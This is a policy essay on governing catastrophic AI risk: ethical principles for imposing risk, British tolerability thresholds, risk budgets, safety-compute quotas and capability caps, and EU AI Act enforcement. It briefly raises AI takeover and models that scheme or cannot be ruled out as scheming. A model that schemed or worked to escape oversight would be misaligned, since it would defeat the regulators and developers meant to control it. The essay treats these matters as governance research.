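Even a well-informed, disinterested and elected body needs some principle for deciding which risks it may impose. The most demanding principle is to require everyone's actual consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk explains that any resident could then forbid everyone else to drive in her town. With AI, one objector in any country could stop development, including work that might save people who are dying now, and future generations couldn't give or refuse consent.

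Hypothetical consent avoids the veto because it depends on what people would agree to under fair conditions. John Rawls imagined them choosing a society without knowing their place in it, or even the odds of each place, and argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi gave them an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that they would choose the highest expected well-being. Both thought experiments can include foreigners on equal terms. But for AI, the worst position might belong to someone killed by a misaligned system or to a child who dies of a disease that AI would have cured, so Rawls's rule doesn't clearly favour either choice. Including future generations is harder, because the choice affects whether they will exist. According to the encyclopedia's entry, these thought experiments are unlikely to help much with real risks, which don't consist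 of ignorance about one's own place in society.

Philosophers who rely on hypothetical consent also disagree about whether to judge a policy before or after its outcomes are known. Before a vaccination campaign, each child may have good reason to accept a tiny risk of a fatal reaction, but afterwards the one child who suffered such a reaction has a much stronger complaint. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) argues that the later perspective is defensible, while admitting that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities. If AI killed everyone, the decision to accept that risk would be easy to condemn from this perspective, since there would be no surviving beneficiaries to weigh against the victims.

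A government could instead add up the expected benefits and harms. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that, for people who already exist, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

The case for accepting the risk is strongest for people who would die while waiting. About 0.7% of the world's people, or roughly 57 million, die each year. If superintelligence could prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. This counts only existing people and weighs every death equally. Assuming that superintelligence would prevent every death immediately is extremely optimistic, because new treatments take time to test and distribute.

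Bostrom's comparison also leaves out that patients can refuse surgery. His surgeon would operate on everyone at once, including healthy people who had said no. His calculation counts people in other countries equally but doesn't require their consent.

The result changes if future generations count. Extinction would then be far worse than delay, and a small reduction in risk could justify a very long wait. Bostrom stresses in the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he leaves this perspective out, and that anyone deciding what is best overall would have to consider it.

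Many people also want to avoid a large disaster more than expected deaths alone would justify. The encyclopedia gives the example of choosing between a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. Someone who counts only expected deaths has to choose the second, which has half as many, but a cautious person might reasonably choose the first.

Rights protect individuals more, but they raise a problem that Robert Nozick posed in 1974: how small does the chance of a harm have to be before imposing it no longer violates someone's rights? If any chance of harm violates rights, ordinary life becomes impossible. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two possible solutions, setting a threshold or letting people impose risks if they compensate for the harm, and concludes that both face serious practical problems. Steigleder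 (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, looks for principles that respect the rights of both those who impose risks and those who bear them. Endörfer expects compensation to play an immensely important role in any compromise, but it can't play that role when the harm is extinction.

Hansson's solution is more useful to a government. He argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but they all benefit from being able to travel. AI developers don't obviously meet this condition. A farmer in Malawi exposes nobody in San Francisco to a comparable danger, so she would have to benefit in some other way, such as by getting affordable medicines. Future generations can inherit benefits, but they can't expose anyone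 alive today to risk in return. People who are dying have a strong claim to a system that speeds up cures, but their need alone doesn't entitle a company to endanger everyone else.

When people disagree about whether to accept the remaining risk, democratic authorisation settles who decides. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites the political theorists Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas for the principle that people affected by a public decision should have input into it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI technologists are setting risk tolerances themselves, without democratic deliberation.

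However, a vote doesn't by itself limit the risk that a majority can impose on others. A healthy majority can outvote the sick, the living can ignore future generations, and voters in one country can endanger people in another. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous Congress would represent only a small share of the people exposed. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate the catastrophic risks of AI. If so, a national vote can't make every risk permissible.

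### How Britain sets tolerable risk

British safety regulation limits the risk to any individual and also weighs costs against benefits. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace and industrial safety, first published its approach in 1988. It was responding to Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a nuclear power station and argued that the public should have an accurate account of important industrial risks.

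A later version, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, divides risks into three regions. An *unacceptable* risk rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. An activity with a *tolerable* risk may continue if the risk is properly assessed, reduced as far as reasonably practicable, and reviewed periodically. In practice, operators must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A *broadly acceptable* risk is so small that HSE would not usually require further measures to reduce it.

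HSE suggests these boundaries for the risk of death:

- **Workers:** more than 1 in 1,000 a year is unacceptable for any but fairly exceptional groups.
- **Members of the public:** more than 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable when others impose the risk "in the wider interest of society".
- **Everyone:** less than 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable.
- **Large accidents:** an accident that kills 50 or more people at one industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

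The last figure comes from a political judgement. In the 1970s and 1980s, people on Canvey Island, on the Thames, lived near a cluster of hazardous industrial plants. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after the plants were improved, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE based its criterion on that judgement. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues* describes a similar division of work. Parliament defines the public attitude to major hazards, with advice from experts and consultation with those affected, and gives HSE the power to regulate the sites. The same idea of tolerability is still central to the decisions of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator.

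### Why the figures don't carry over to extinction

Suppose AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone. Each person's risk would equal HSE's limit for the public. But with 8.2 billion people, the expected toll would be 820,000 deaths a year, and the chance of extinction over a century would be about 1%.

If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, HSE's figure for large accidents implies that an accident that kills 8.2 billion people may happen at most once in 820 billion years. That limit is 82 million times stricter than the first, which comes from the same document.

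HSE didn't intend either figure for this purpose. It describes its criteria as guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks, and warns that the one for large accidents may not be suitable even for dam failures. Regulators also disagree about much smaller disasters. According to Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry.

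A limit on individual risk works when the rest of society survives, because other people can care for the injured, compensate families, find the cause and tighten the rules. HSE's tolerable region depends on this kind of review, which would be impossible after extinction. HSE also accepts that some consequences are too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood". Applied literally, that principle would forbid any AI development that might cause extinction, so a legislature still has to choose whether to set the permitted probability above zero.

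### Greenblatt's 0.25%

Greenblatt's limit covers a company's whole existence, so it isn't directly comparable with HSE's annual figures. Spread evenly over 25 years, it would be about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is HSE's upper limit for members of the public.

His guess about typical moral views assumes that no rival is applying pressure and that the alternative to going ahead is to wait and make AI safer. During a delay, more people would die of old age or prematurely of other causes, and society could collapse or suffer another existential catastrophe. Going ahead disrupts people's lives and risks the loss of human control over the future. For reference, he gives the world's annual death rate of 0.7% and the rate of about 0.2% for people under 50 in developed countries. He has some sympathy for a risk limit of 1%.

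Greenblatt gives extra weight to the views of people in developed countries because they have more power. This weighting may help predict which limit governments will adopt, but it is a poor reason to think the limit is fair. People in poorer countries could have more to gain from new medicines, or more to fear from a technology they don't control, and either would be a reason to ask them.

If the catastrophe kills everyone, the expected toll at 0.25% is

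8.2 billion × 0.0025 = 20.5 million deaths.

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a 1 in 400 risk amounts to about 20 million expected deaths, roughly as many as occur worldwide in four months. At a limit of 1%, the expected toll is 82 million. These figures are averages over two possible outcomes, one in which the catastrophe never happens and one in which everyone dies. Not every existential catastrophe would kill everyone, however. Greenblatt thinks one caused by AI would kill slightly less than half of humanity on average, which lowers the expected toll at 1 in 400 to about 10 million but leaves the survivors without control of their future.

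### One budget for the whole industry

A limit for each company lets the total risk grow with the number of companies. If ten developers each have an independent 0.25% chance of causing an extinction, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 0.0025)¹⁰ ≈ 2.5%.

The expected toll is then about 200 million, which is why Greenblatt prefers a shared budget. If ten developers split a budget of 0.25% equally, each could use 0.025%. A company could adopt this approach on its own by estimating its share of the industry and limiting itself to the same share of the budget.

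The calculation changes if the developers' risks aren't independent. If all ten models would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the total risk stays at 0.25%. Greenblatt would still attribute the full 0.25% to each company, much as he would hold each of three people who shot someone at the same moment responsible for murder. That is a sensible way to assign blame, but a regulator that added up the ten figures would overestimate the danger. It would need to estimate the industry's total risk as well as each company's.

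Many developers currently measure marginal risk, the risk their model adds relative to a baseline such as a competitor's model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines can let total risk rise without anyone noticing. A fixed budget for total risk would expose the increase. Whenever a new company arrived, either the existing companies would have to give up some of their shares of the budget or the newcomer would have to stay out.

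If companies could trade shares, one could buy another's unused permission to endanger the public, and the seller would be paid while the people exposed received nothing. Ordinary pollution markets have a milder form of this ethical problem. A government could instead auction the shares and spend the money on the public's behalf, but an auction wouldn't show that anyone had consented to the risk.

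### Making acceptance more legitimate

In the most defensible arrangement, a legislature would set the limit on risk, a regulator would judge whether each activity met it, and developers would supply the evidence but have no vote. A waiver would require both the regulator and the legislature to agree, while either of them, or the national leader, could order a temporary halt. This makes it easier to stop than to proceed, which is appropriate when only a mistaken decision to proceed might be irreversible.

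Before voting, the legislature should see the risk in plain figures, including the expected deaths at home and abroad, the period covered and the range of expert estimates. Nobody who owns shares in a developer should take part. One official could argue for future generations and another for patients who might die during a delay, so that neither group depends on legislators to remember it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions proposals to have panels of different interest groups inform risk thresholds. A panel of ordinary people chosen by lottery would be harder for organised interests to dominate and could include people from other countries.

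A country that plans to accept the risk should notify foreign governments, give them a chance to object, and answer each objection publicly. It could also commit to sharing the benefits, which would bring the decision closer to Hansson's condition. A serious near miss should reopen the decision even before a waiver expires.

Even with all these procedures, most of the people affected would have no vote. Some governments would object on behalf of citizens they don't allow to vote, and an advocate for future generations can only guess what those generations would want. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* said years ago that people around the world should democratically decide the limits on AI systems, but admitted that the company didn't know how to design a process for this.

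Halting AI development also affects people who never agreed to it, including patients who die waiting for a cure, so neither halting nor continuing can have everyone's consent. But most people would survive a halt and could still debate and reverse it, which would be impossible after extinction. A legislature that can't ask everyone should set a stricter limit for the risks it imposes on others than its own citizens would accept for themselves.

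## Requiring developers to spend a share of resources on safety

If no developer can demonstrate adequate safety yet, a government could require all of them to spend a minimum share of their resources on research into making AI safe and showing that it is. A strict limit on risk doesn't, by itself, produce the knowledge needed to meet it.

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use (recounted in Gan, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026). OpenAI had made a more specific promise in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people and committed to it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

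*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never got close to that amount, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Both heads of the team left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Jan Leike, one of the heads, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%.

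The wording of the promise made it hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth year. The words "to date" also tied the amount to what OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's compute doubled every year, 5% of the 2023 amount would be about 0.6% of its compute by the fourth year. A law should therefore set the quota as a share of current resources, measure it over a short period, and let an outsider check it.

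### What developers spend now

Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate covers one week and relies on the company's own classification. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says that it expects such numbers to shift if developers coordinate a slowdown, and that it wants embedded evaluators to monitor them.

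Safety's share of Anthropic's total compute must be lower than 6%, because the company also uses compute to serve customers. Gan calculates from Anthropic's financial statements that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If research used 70% of the total, safety used about 4%.

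Safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, Anthropic points out in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), so 6% of compute doesn't mean 6% of the effort. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with Bengio's third, which is a share of budgets and includes ethical use.

### Money, staff or compute

A quota could count any of the three. Accountants can audit money, but a company has a lot of freedom in what it counts as safety spending, and could include its lawyers, its customer-support filters and part of its chief executive's salary.

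A requirement could be based on staff numbers, which are easy to check and measure a scarce resource. But a company can easily retitle existing staff as safety researchers, and people are doing a shrinking share of the research. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's Claude models led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A developer could meet a staffing quota while using all its AI agents to make models more capable.

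Compute is harder to disguise. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can already verify or will soon be able to. However, a compute quota would reward a company for running huge experiments even when a few researchers using little compute might have learned more. A safety quota would work better if it counted money and compute together, valuing compute at its rental price. A limit on capabilities research, meaning research that makes models more capable, should count compute, because such research at the frontier requires a great deal of it.

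### Logging, auditing and capping

The AI Futures Project has worked out how such a limit could operate. In November 2026, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed five steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips. Each entry records how long the job ran, who started it, and details such as the model, data or code. Research jobs also need a record of any AI agents they launched.
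2. The company converts its different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs, using both AI and people. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety.
3. It publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as other work.
4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.
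5. The company, voluntarily or by law, keeps capabilities work below a fixed share and moves the rest of its compute elsewhere.

Larsen and Dean illustrate the change with an imaginary company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
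| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 4% for other research is about 6% of the hypothetical company's research compute, similar to Anthropic's July figure. Most of the compute freed by the change goes to customers.

According to Lifland, the auditor must check that the company is using its known chips as it says and isn't using any the auditor doesn't know about. Using hidden chips could defeat a waiting period as easily as a cap.

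Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method could withstand the pressure a real slowdown would create. In the longer web version, they argue that auditors could limit the error to about 6% with further measures. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities might be using 21%. That would weaken a cap without making it useless. The same error would be much worse for a small safety quota, since it is larger than the 4% the imaginary company starts with.

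They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an AI-driven surge in AI progress by a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to set up something more durable.

A percentage cap also allows more capabilities research as companies buy more chips. Gan assumes a developer's compute doubles every six months, which is about how fast Anthropic's compute spending grew in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, 15% of next year's compute equals 60% of this year's, so the imaginary company could soon do almost as much capabilities research as it does now. It would still be far behind where it would have been without the cap. But a government that wants to hold capabilities research steady would have to lower the percentage regularly or limit the absolute amount.

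### Why a floor is different from a ceiling

A floor sets the least a company must spend on safety, and a ceiling sets the most it may spend on capabilities. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and divides them as in the example above. The government could impose a 15% floor on safety or a 20% ceiling on capabilities research:

| | Now | With the floor alone | With the ceiling alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
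| Capabilities research | 64 | 64 | 20 |
| Safety and other research | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| Everything else | 32 | 21 | 76 |

With the floor, the company takes 11 units from its customers for safety research and develops new models as fast as before. The ceiling slows development but may not lead to any extra safety research. A government that wants both slower development and more safety research therefore needs both rules.

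A high enough minimum share does slow capabilities research. If the company had to spend a third of its research compute on safety and wanted to keep 64 units for capabilities, it would need 32 for safety, leaving only 4 of its 100 units for everything else. It would probably cut capabilities research instead. Once its total compute doubled, though, it could put 64 units into capabilities and 32 into safety and still have 104 left.

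In an August 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose results they publish. This would leave at most 5% for capabilities.

Requiring a minimum share for safety may be worthwhile even if it doesn't slow capabilities. Gan, an economist, models a developer that goes from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the top experts in 18 months. The developer starts with 50% of its compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. Raising safety to 14.8% by taking compute from serving customers doesn't delay any capability, but in the model it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. Taking the same total compute from customers but spending more of the safety compute early cuts the probability to about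 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later.

The size of these reductions depends on the assumed productivity of safety research. Gan takes the 75% from an AI Futures Project example and sets that productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would bring the risk down to 40%. If safety research is much less productive than assumed, the floor reduces risk much less. The remaining risk is also very high by any standard a regulator would choose.

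Taking the compute for safety work from capabilities research also delays capabilities progress, but by less than one might expect. When Gan's developer halves its research share, it reaches the final stage only 4.1 months later, because Gan assumes that half the compute still gives about 70% of the speed, and the company's compute keeps growing. For the same reason, a company that already puts most of its compute into research loses little speed by giving up some of it. Using Anthropic's 2026 accounts, Gan finds that customers would probably lose fewer services for each reduction in risk if the compute came from capabilities research rather than from customers. The accounts don't separate research from free users, so better data could change this result.

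### Relabelling and mixed research

A company under a quota will be tempted to count its ordinary research as safety research. The label could be accurate, since training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Lifland and colleagues expect most research to mix safety with other aims, and the company will always know more about its research than the regulator does.

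Their answer is to make companies publish the results and nearly all the code from the safety share. A company that used this share for capabilities research would pay for all of it and give its rivals the benefit. The auditor would then mostly have to check that the company had published the work. But companies would avoid using their best models and methods in research they had to publish, so the results might tell them little about those models. Publication would also give any capability advances to foreign developers. Lifland and colleagues would start with a quota of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and raise it towards 25% if it worked.

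A ceiling gives companies a similar reason to relabel capabilities work as safety work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to count too much as capabilities work rather than too little. They suggest dropping the exemption for safety work if experts can't agree on what to exempt. This would make the ceiling harder to evade, but companies' safety research would then compete with their capabilities research for the same limited compute. A separate quota for published safety work would ease that problem.

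A regulator should be suspicious if a company reports a large fall in capabilities research while its models keep improving as fast as before on private tests. The company might be hiding compute or misclassifying jobs, or its safety research might be advancing capabilities more than anyone realised.

Even genuine safety research can advance capabilities. Lifland and colleagues assume in their model that the 25% safety share speeds up capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which doubles the effective capabilities share from 5% to 10%. Gan tests how much a regulator loses by fixing the shares before knowing how safety research works. At the main budget, not knowing how productive the research is adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, but not knowing whether it also advances capabilities adds up to 5.9 points. In the second case, the regulator could have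 required more safety work at the same cost to customers. A regulator with a quota should therefore measure these side effects early, for example by having auditors estimate how much each large safety project would improve the company's next model.

### Ideas, people and rich companies

Devoting more resources to safety may not produce much more knowledge. Gan assumes that doubling safety compute from 5% to 10% raises the rate of learning by only about a fifth, because some learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns. Lifland does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. Every developer could therefore meet a resource quota and still have no safety case.

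But one of Kahn's sources said that a shortage of compute had held back the more ambitious plans of OpenAI's Superalignment team. A regulator that has rejected several safety cases also knows which evidence was missing. It could reserve part of the quota for research to fill those gaps, such as work on better ways to detect scheming, and check each year whether the research had strengthened any of the failed arguments. If spending kept rising and the same steps in those arguments kept failing, more money would probably not solve the problem.

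Hiring carefully may delay safety work, which Gan finds is worth most when done early. In Gan's model, a developer can put more than a third of its compute into safety from the start and learn from it immediately. A real company would first need people to use that compute and experiments to run on it. A sensible compromise might be to set larger quotas for compute than for staff in the first year, because developers can use AI agents and existing teams while they recruit.

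Both kinds of rule can favour rich companies. Logging and auditing cost a small developer relatively more, even if the required percentage is the same for everyone. Under a 15% ceiling, a company with ten times the compute of a rival may still do ten times the capabilities research. A new company with few customers would be at a further disadvantage, because it might have to rent out its chips or leave them idle, while an established rival could use the compute barred from research to serve customers. Applying the rules only to companies above an absolute amount of compute would protect small developers, as long as large ones couldn't avoid the rules by splitting up. Published safety research would also help small developers.

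### A levy for independent research

A government could instead tax frontier developers and pay other people to do the research. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. A 2% levy on $200 billion of annual compute spending, for example, would raise $4 billion a year. Lifland and colleagues would allow something similar, letting companies meet their safety quota by donating compute to outside nonprofits.

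A levy avoids the relabelling problem because the company doesn't choose the projects. Independent researchers can also study questions whose answers might embarrass a developer. However, they usually lack access to the newest models and their training records, and much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies. A government could ease this by collecting part of the levy as compute and requiring developers to give approved researchers secure access to their models. It would still need a competent funding agency, and outside groups might take years to hire enough good people.

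A levy, like a floor, doesn't limit capabilities research. A small one would barely affect how many chips companies buy. A levy makes more sense alongside a company quota than in place of one, because some safety work needs independence from developers and some needs daily access to the systems they are building.

### Political feasibility

Audited disclosure could come first and may not need a new law. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies report their resource split in the safety frameworks they already publish under California's SB 53, so that misreporting would carry some legal risk. They suggest later moving it to financial disclosures, where the penalties are heavier. Anthropic has shown that a company can publish at least part of the split.

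A cap is a much bigger request, since going from 64% to 15% means giving up more than three quarters of capabilities compute. According to Lifland, Amodei favours blocking models that cross capability thresholds without better safety, and the two disagree about which approach is more promising. Lifland and Dean would ideally combine a cap with a waiting period, because the cap takes effect immediately and the waiting period matters more later. If one is clearly more feasible, they would push for it. At present that is the waiting period, which Amodei has proposed.

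Companies might tolerate a cap because they could sell much of the compute they took away from research. Anthropic has said that demand for its compute has historically exceeded what it had available. Being able to use the compute elsewhere also makes a cap easier to defend against the worry about China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which it could use to run AI throughout the economy while development slowed. That advantage would shrink if export controls failed, and it would matter less if China pooled its compute and American companies could not.

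A conditional cap might attract more support. The think tank IFP proposes setting thresholds for severe risk from automated AI research. The government would act only if developers crossed one, by offering incentives to move compute and talent to other work, such as serving customers and building applications. Incentives are less restrictive than a legal limit, but a company that expects to win the race may turn them down.

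Leicht describes the interest in slowing AI as a "fragile consensus" that changes from week to week, partly because nobody has agreed on what a slowdown would involve. A law requiring audited disclosure and a 5% quota for published safety research looks achievable under these conditions. It would cost the companies little and create the records that a later cap needs, but on its own it would not slow any of them down.

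## What the EU AI Act allows when risk cannot be shown acceptable

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, take a model off the market because it is too risky, a power that no American state law on frontier AI gives to officials. However, the Act does not require developers to show that a model is safe or get permission before releasing it. If no developer could show that its models' risk was acceptable, the models would stay on the market until the Commission acted.

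### Which models the Act covers

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". In the Act, this term means a risk, specific to the most capable models, of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

*Article 51* places a model in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Act's compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, so it probably covers many of the models those laws may miss.

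The threshold of 10²⁵ operations may soon cover too many models. The independent experts who drafted the EU's guidance for these models assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years, and urge the Commission to update it.

A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet the capability condition, according to the text of Article 52 published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. To contest the presumption of systemic risk, the developer has to demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model poses no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025). This is an inability argument, with the burden of proof on the developer. If the argument fails, the extra duties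 apply, but this doesn't block the release.

### What Article 55 requires

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out four of these duties. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, without undue delay;
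- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The article doesn't specify how far the developer has to reduce the risk. Suppose a company has tested its model thoroughly, applied every safeguard it knows, and still puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%. It can argue that it has assessed and mitigated the risk, as the law requires. The Commission can reply that the risk hasn't been mitigated if a 2% chance remains. The article sets no numerical limit that would settle the dispute, and the company can sell the model in the meantime.

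*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, points out that the Act doesn't require an outside evaluation before release either. The Act does require a "stop" button or similar procedure, in a passage that Perez quotes, but only for "high-risk systems", a separate category based mainly on what a system is used for.

### How the Code defines acceptable risk

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) partly supplies the standard missing from Article 55. Developers who sign its Safety and Security chapter commit to keeping systemic risks "acceptable", a word Article 55 doesn't use, but each company decides which risks are acceptable.

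The company first writes a safety framework that includes its criteria for acceptable risk. For the main risks, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. In biology, for example, a low tier might be helping a novice follow published laboratory instructions, and a higher one might be helping an expert design a new pathogen. The company describes the safeguards it would need at each tier, estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached, and justifies its criteria. It also has to say whether governments or other outsiders have input into its decisions to proceed.

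The company then identifies and analyses a model's risks and compares them with the criteria, adding a safety margin. Like the margin under a capability cap, this margin has to allow for later improvements in the model and abilities the tests missed, but it also has to allow for safeguards that might fail. Under the Code, the company chooses the size of the margin and has to show that it is appropriate.

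A company can proceed if it finds its model's risk acceptable. If not, it commits not to proceed until the risk is acceptable. It may have to keep the model off the market, restrict access to it, or withdraw it if it is already on sale. The company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2025) describes this as a go/no-go decision that covers development and use as well as release.

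The procedure makes no exception for a company that has run out of safeguards. Read literally, it is therefore a stronger commitment to stop than any Stelling and colleagues found in the companies' own frameworks. If every signatory honestly applied strict criteria and failed to meet them, the Code would produce a moratorium among them without any action by the Commission.

But a company that writes its own criteria can write lenient ones. The Code doesn't require a maximum probability of catastrophe, and a capability tier can hide a large risk if the safeguards attached to it are weak. The Code requires frameworks to be at least "state-of-the-art", which doesn't help much when the best existing methods are inadequate. In a recital, an introductory passage, the Code acknowledges the precautionary principle for cases where the data don't permit a complete assessment, but it concludes only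 that companies should consider trends in AI development when identifying risks.

The Code does make it harder to lower the standard quietly. A signatory that changes its framework must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the change. It must also reassess the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework has become inadequate. Those grounds include a serious incident or near miss, involving its own models or similar ones, that suggests the risk is unacceptable. The break-in at Hugging Face could therefore oblige OpenAI's rivals to reassess their frameworks too.

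### Signing the Code or staying out

Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act, and the Act does not list a breach of the Code as a ground for a fine. To fine a company, the Commission would have to show that the company had broken the Act itself, though this would be easier if the company had broken a commitment in its own framework.

Most leading Western developers signed, with the notable exception of Meta, Euronews (2026) reported. A company that stays out must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", so it bears the burden of explaining its methods. It can also expect more requests for information and has to answer them in more detail, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

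If no developer can show that its risk is acceptable, companies have an incentive to stay outside the Code or to loosen their own criteria. A signatory that honestly judged its risk unacceptable would have to stop to keep its promise, while a company outside the Code could continue until the Commission intervened. If a signatory loosened its criteria instead, the AI Office would have to argue that the new ones were inadequate. The Code works best when some developers can meet their criteria and the others need pressure to catch up.

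### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duties took effect in August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). That extension doesn't apply to models released this year.

The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers when those dialogues are not sufficient, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The formal powers are in Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the Act.

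| Step | What the Commission needs | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | A stated legal basis and purpose | The developer supplies complete and accurate information |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Insufficient information about compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate | The developer gives access, including source code if asked; the Commission or its experts do the testing |
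| Request mitigation (Article 93) | An evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU | The Commission shows grounds for concern |
| Request restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | A "necessary and appropriate" measure | The Commission justifies the measure |
| Fine the developer (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, after giving the developer a chance to respond | The Commission proves the breach |

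The burden of proof moves from the developer to the Commission as the measures become more severe. At first the developer has to hand over documents and open its model to testing, but the Commission has to justify any change it wants the developer to make. This is a serious weakness when the evidence is ambiguous, because the model may stay on the market under the Act, whereas an affirmative safety requirement would keep it off.

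The Commission could try to treat the lack of evidence as grounds for concern. Suppose its experts evaluated a model, found that it could break into companies' networks, and concluded that the developer couldn't rule out scheming. That dangerous capability and gap in the safeguards seem enough for "serious and substantiated concern", even if the experts hadn't shown that a catastrophe was likely. A bare statement that nobody can prove the model safe probably isn't enough, because it would apply to every frontier model whatever the evaluation found.

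Withdrawal doesn't formally require an evaluation, because Article 93 mentions one only for mitigation. In principle, the Commission could therefore move faster in an emergency. But a company that challenged the decision would argue that the Commission lacked evidence that such a drastic measure was necessary, so the Commission would be unwise to skip the evaluation if it had time for one.

The article also has a gap. It lets the Commission ask companies to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the general duties on documentation and representation in the EU, but it doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. To enforce those duties, the Commission has to request mitigation or withdrawal, or fine the company for a breach.

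All these measures are formally requests, but a developer can be fined for refusing one or for withholding information or access. This makes it risky to keep unfavourable test results from the AI Office. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, as saying that being based in the US does not put a company beyond the Act's reach.

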